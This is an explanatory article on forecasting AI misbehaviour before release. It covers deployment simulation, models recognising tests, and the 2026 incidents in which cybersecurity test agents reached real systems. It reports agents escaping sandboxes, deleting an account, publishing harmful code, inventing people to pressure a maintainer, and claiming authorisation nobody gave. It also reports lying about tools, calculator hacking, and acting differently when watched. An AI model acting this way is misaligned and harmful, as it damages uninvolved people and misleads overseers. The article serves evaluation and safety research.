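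Across 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

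The team's formal test compared the same two forecasts. If K of N real replies misbehaved, a forecast rate q receives the penalty

−[K × ln q + (N − K) × ln(1 − q)] / N,

which on average is smallest when q is the true rate. Deployment simulation had a lower penalty than the assumption of unchanged rates for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so it brought no overall gain. It did better for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. A developer does not know in advance which rates will change, and so can't use the simulation only where it helps.

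Individual forecasts varied from excellent to badly misleading. The rates in this selection are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
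| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. OpenAI could have released the model believing it had almost eliminated calculator hacking.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. The team knows of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period. For GPT-5.4, the team concludes that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 replies per 100,000. This assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, but the only evidence that it is this sensitive comes from calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

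### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Let r(5.4→5.2) be its misbehaviour rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) the rate in real use. Then

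forecast / actual = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the simulated environment. These effects can cancel out, so if the old conversations halve the rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast is exactly right by luck.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the use of old conversations accounts for a factor of at most about 2.5, and the environment for at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be much better, but the GPT-5.4 results cannot confirm it.

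People's use of ChatGPT also changes over time. For a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although the largest shifts occurred between models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

### A language model in place of the tools

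An agent that edits files and sends network requests is harder to simulate than a chatbot, because a single session can contain hundreds of tool calls, and each may depend on earlier ones. Recreating every outside system exactly is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's team therefore used a tool simulator, a language model that plays the part of the tools. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues had published a version of this idea in 2024. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, its coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

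- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a failed connection.
- **A copy of the code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands in it that don't need a network.
- **A searchable collection of real tool calls and responses** from other sessions.
- **Read-only access to network services**, so that it can look up what a request would have returned.

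To measure realism, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 two endings of the same session, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a large improvement, but it shows only that one judge couldn't tell the endings apart, and the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against versions of that judge. A simulated response can also be realistic but wrong. If an agent tries to delete a shared folder, "permission denied" and "folder deleted" are both believable, but the real system would have returned only one of them. Better evidence comes from a second check, in which GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often with simulated tools as in real sessions. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5,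 but no real results to compare them with.

Like any log, the original session is less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one. A more capable model is likely to try things its predecessor never did, and the simulator has the least real data on those actions.

### A failure too rare for a million conversations

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of 1 million conversations contains it at least once is

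1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, even a perfect audit of a million conversations would find no examples of it more than nine times out of ten. A service that handled 100 million conversations a week would still produce the failure about ten times a week. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 3 in a million, which is 30 times the rate in this example.

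Grader errors make this harder. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a million conversations will produce about ten false alarms and probably no real failure. People can check ten replies by hand, but the raw count would be useless as an estimate of the real failure rate.

The paper suggests a form of importance sampling that draws risky conversations more often. This would help with dangerous requests that people already make, but not with failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because old conversations may give the model no opportunity to use it.

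### Models that recognise a test

A language model may notice that it is being tested and act differently as a result. Evaluation awareness means either the model's ability to recognise a test or its stated belief that it is in one. In principle, a perfectly realistic test avoids the problem, since a model can't respond to a difference it can't observe. OpenAI hoped that using real conversations would bring its tests close to that level of realism.

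Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations with ordinary tests of GPT-5.2, including programming tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or scheme. They used three measures:

| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the exchange a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how others will oversee or score it | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |
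| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

On all three, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or doing homework.

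In this comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but in a real forecast the new model continues conversations containing an older model's replies, which might reveal that it is in a simulation. That doesn't seem to have made GPT-5.4 more likely to identify a conversation as a test, at least judging by its written reasoning, which mentioned being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies and 2.2 of every 100,000 replies after release.

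But past conversations rarely include the situations that worry safety researchers most, so researchers have to invent them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to make such tests realistic. The team put models in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another language model played the users and the tools. The team copied details of a real coding agent, Claude Code, by inspecting the requests it sends.

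The researchers wanted to know whether models recognise a test from its setting or from its task. They summarised their own real coding sessions, ran the same tasks in the simulator, and had models pick which of two transcripts came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so the setting was quite convincing. But the models could still tell sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the stakes were unusually high.

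Across all the scenarios, the Opus 4.5 version brought up the possibility of a test unprompted in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The institute found no confirmed sabotage by these models, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, though the two newer Claude models often refused the work openly. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, which these tests could miss. They add that suspicion doesn't undermine the result if the same task would cause the same suspicion in real use.

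Counting how often a model mentions being tested can badly understate how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. It spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, but when asked afterwards it identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5%. A developer who tracked only the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the tests had become more convincing.

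Reading a model's internal activity might reveal awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal signal in six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. But the signal for any given prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model said anything about a test. It is hard to know whether the signal or the model's output is right, because nobody can see what the model has recognised.

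Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it recognised a test, which gave them a known answer to check other methods against. They also trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's activity before the symbol appeared, and none predicted it reliably. The tests were easy to recognise, so the methods may well do worse on subtle ones.

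### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the exchanges it takes part in, and misbehaves at one rate when it suspects a test and at another when it does not. Its overall rate is

a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when not).

If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't, a test that it recognises 99% of the time will show misbehaviour in about 0.15% of cases. In real use, where it suspects a test 5% of the time, it will misbehave in about 4.8% of cases. If the two rates are equal, the test is accurate however often the model recognises it. Researchers disagree about which of these scenarios is closer to the truth.

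In some experiments, models clearly refuse more often when told they are being tested. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. Telling a model that the conversation was a formal safety test raised its refusal rate by 13.8 percentage points on average, and the rate rose for every model in every language. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points. In a milder comparison, telling a model that a safety team would review its logged replies raised refusals by 4.6 points over telling it only that the replies were logged.

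However, being told about a test is different from noticing one, because a model may treat the note as an instruction to be strict. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports results that support this doubt. Across 35 open models, telling them that a grader would assess the reply reduced compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it by 5.8 points. If models behaved well only when they expected a test, the second note should have increased compliance.

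Nayan and colleagues also found that only 21 of 140 wording changes had a statistically significant effect, and that a model's skill at detecting tests was only weakly related to most of their other measures. Garg and colleagues cite a study by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models differed by more than one percentage point in how often they complied. Many of the models in these studies are fairly small, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones.

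Other researchers change the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. This method avoids the problem with explicit notes, but it may affect more than awareness. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They found 5,000 neurons whose activity changed when the model wrote about being in a test, and held those neurons at their usual level. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and it also refused fewer harmful requests. The missing remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from the neurons' direct influence on refusing. Awareness that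 the model never wrote down could explain some of the rest.

When models do behave differently in tests, the reason is uncertain. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that models give safety researchers the behaviour they seem to expect, rather than hiding bad intentions, as is commonly feared. Models told that they were talking to real users still classified 15% to 55% of exchanges as tests, depending on the model and the style of writing. The researchers argue that a model hiding bad intentions should behave well whenever it suspects a test, yet some models misbehave even when told that the users are real. They admit that a cautious model with bad intentions might not act on every suspicion. If they are right, a test that models recognise could overstate the danger as easily as understate it.

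The evidence so far suggests that the effect is real for some models and some cues but far from universal. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Deployment simulation can forecast behaviour without settling the dispute, provided that the model is about as suspicious in simulation as in real use. AISI's sabotage tests lack this advantage because real examples of such tasks are scarce. In 2026 some agents made the opposite mistake and took real systems for simulated ones.

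### Checking the forecasts from outside

OpenAI wrote the forecasts, ran the simulations, built the graders and measured the results, all for its own models. The team deserves credit for registering its hypotheses publicly and reporting that the main one failed. But outsiders can't inspect the private conversations or the individual replies behind the published rates. Using the same graders before and after release can also hide their errors. If a grader misses half of all lies both times, the forecast and the result can still agree even though the true rate is twice as high.

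Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public set of conversations from people who had free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

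Graders use a model's private reasoning to detect dishonesty, but external researchers usually can't read that either. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat contains ordinary chat rather than long sessions with tools, so it can't be used to test how an agent would behave with access to someone's files. It is also unknown how accurate the forecasts are for other companies' models, because OpenAI could compare forecasts only with real use of ChatGPT.

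## The 2026 incidents: test agents that reached real systems

A simulated robot that falls downstairs cannot break anything real, because its commands go to a physics engine instead of motors. But a software agent's command that works on an imitation website usually works on a real one too, so exploring in simulation is safe only if a barrier keeps the agent's messages from reaching the outside world. In 2026, several AI developers and testers discovered that their barriers were missing or had failed.

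The cases came from cybersecurity tests. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, a model has to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into computers that the testers have set up. Before releasing a model, developers run such tests to learn how much it could help a criminal, and they switch off the filters that normally block this kind of work.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models gained access to real systems at three organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The instructions also didn't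 specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by publication had not noticed the access.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It noted in its written reasoning that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued. In one run it deleted a user's account.

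Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public collection of code, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. It had written beforehand that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it thought was made up.

An unnamed internal research model also concluded that it was in a simulation and broke into an outside system. It stopped later, when it recognised the name of a real company.

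In its first account, Anthropic treated this last case as a hopeful sign because the newest of the three models had behaved best. Its longer September study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), weakened that conclusion. Researchers restarted the internal model from the moment it recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

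The replays also showed what did change each model's behaviour:

| Model | View of the target in its written reasoning | What it did | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued until it lost access | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Continued until the session ended | An unambiguous statement that the system was real |
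| Internal research model | Simulated at first, then real | Stopped | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real |

The September study added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise going, and it then entered outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out. The July search had missed the January incident, so this one could have missed something too.

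### Three causes

Anthropic's tests had an open connection by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later put the number of compromised services at four, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. Checking the network settings before each run would have caught Anthropic's mistake, but not the flaw that OpenAI's models used.

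The UK government's AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models in July. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

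Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about 21%. Anthropic's count was six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's figure combines many tests and models with very different opportunities to do harm, so the low rate does not show that the models are careful.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. He grouped Meta's case, in which a testing error had given a model internet access, with Anthropic's. In his view, the failure they shared was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

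### When 95% sure is not enough

An agent that mistakes reality for a simulation can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test, whereas the opposite mistake only leads it to abandon an exercise it could safely have finished.

Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it is in a test and is considering a step that would do damage if the system were real. Let abandoning a test needlessly cost 1 point and harming a real organisation cost 1,000. The expected costs are

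going ahead: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50,

stopping: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

Stopping has about one-fiftieth the expected loss of going ahead, even though the agent is probably right that it is in a test. Going ahead would make sense only if the harm were less than 19 times as bad as a failed test, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. With the harm set at 1,000, the agent would have to be more than 99.9% sure it was in a test. If it could ask someone who knows, with a loss of 0.1 for asking, that would be better than either choice.

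Mythos 5 gave almost exactly this estimate, 5%, when Anthropic's researchers paused a copy of its run and asked how likely its target was to be real. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. Even at 1%, going ahead in the example would lose 10 points, about ten times as many as stopping. Across many conversations in which the model had admitted some chance of real harm, it went back to being certain 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

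If an over-cautious model keeps stopping in simulations, however, testers learn little about what a criminal could do with it. They can reduce this problem by listing the permitted targets, which gives the model a good reason to attack those and leave everything else alone.

Such a list is also safer than relying on the model to recognise when a system is real. As developers make tests more realistic to keep models from noticing that they are being tested, models also find it harder to tell real targets from simulated ones. A rule against touching unlisted systems works in both simulated and real environments.

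### Faulty tests or reckless models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. There is a good case for this reading. The models had received false information, and breaking into computers was their assigned task. In each incident they pursued only that task and did not deliberately try to escape. If the connection had been closed, as Anthropic had intended, none of the outside organisations would have been harmed.

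By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, which favours whatever conclusion lets the task continue.

In one test of bias, researchers took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from other computers during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps. Part of this difference is reasonable, because the original model interpreted the responses in the context of a false briefing and hours of the exercise, which the fresh copies did not have.

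In a second experiment, researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the harmful software, and added evidence that the system was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A mistaken belief that the target was simulated cannot fully explain the behaviour if weakening that belief leaves the behaviour unchanged.

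Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so its fault was different. When asked whether it was authorised to be there, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. Adding a notice that prohibited access reduced its interactions with the real site from about 69% of replays to 23%, and most of those that remained involved only reading.

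AISI's investigation of its own incident, published on 23 October, also found fault with the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm someone real. It often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

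They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not lower the rate of attacks. In Anthropic's replays, by contrast, telling Mythos 5 unambiguously that a system was real always stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The two experiments concern different incidents, and the placement of the statement may also matter, since Anthropic put it in the model's latest information and AISI put it in the summary of earlier work.

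Another of Anthropic's experiments supports that explanation. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded at the last moment to touch only the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a warning given only at the start might well have had little effect by the end.

The operational reading explains why harm was possible, and the models' conduct explains why it continued after the evidence had changed. Faulty tests probably made the conduct worse. In some of AISI's runs, the instructions misled the agent into concluding that the task had no permitted solution. But AISI notes that agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

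Newer models seem to behave better. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also replayed AISI's incident from one point in the record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

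It is hard to know what these improvements would mean outside a test. In Anthropic's recreation, every model that did serious harm had correctly written that at least part of its surroundings was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved through training or because they recognise evaluations. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation. That advice seems right after these incidents, because a model can also say this when its actions affect real systems.

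### Whether simulated training encouraged it

Agents learn in synthetic software where failure does no real harm, so training might teach them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, and to treat damage in a simulation as acceptable. Anthropic itself suggests that training might teach the first habit, but this remains a hypothesis.

Some evidence supports it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks with imitation websites, some of which had no working solution. In one, the model had no payment card, so it used a colleague's and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox.

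Other evidence counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. Such episodes became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, but they should have become more common if training rewarded them. Late in training, the episodes were also slightly more frequent in Opus 5 than in Mythos 5 on the relevant kinds of task, yet Opus 5 did much less harm in the later tests. Anthropic has not found a definite root cause.

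In a more direct experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model became willing to break out of simulated test environments and attack simulated companies. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to this behaviour, but not that practising in a simulation does so when the rewards are sound.

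Simulated training may also help fix the problem. Anthropic has built exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with more such exercises, starting from the same halfway point in training as the released model. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Each average comes from 60 simulated runs of a single trained model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic had left early versions of the exercises out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

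### Changes to testing

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them under new rules, which it announced on 31 August. Under these rules, tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify the isolation before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, and a live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

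Under one of the new rules, testers should write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if a connection is open by mistake, whereas the old wording would be false and would give the model a reason to conclude that any internet it finds must be simulated.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In a 23 October post, AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly.

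These restrictions make some tests less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, defended AISI's original experiment in Scientific American as "good science and reasonable practice". A tester can recover some realism by allowing access to a few outside services or by building copies of them, but the copies, like any simulator, will not match the real services exactly.

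Anthropic has also made its recreations of the incidents a standard part of testing before release. The published safety assessment of its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful material in public software collections, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the Anthropic incidents with access to the company's records and staff. Its report of 5 November on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up research is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*
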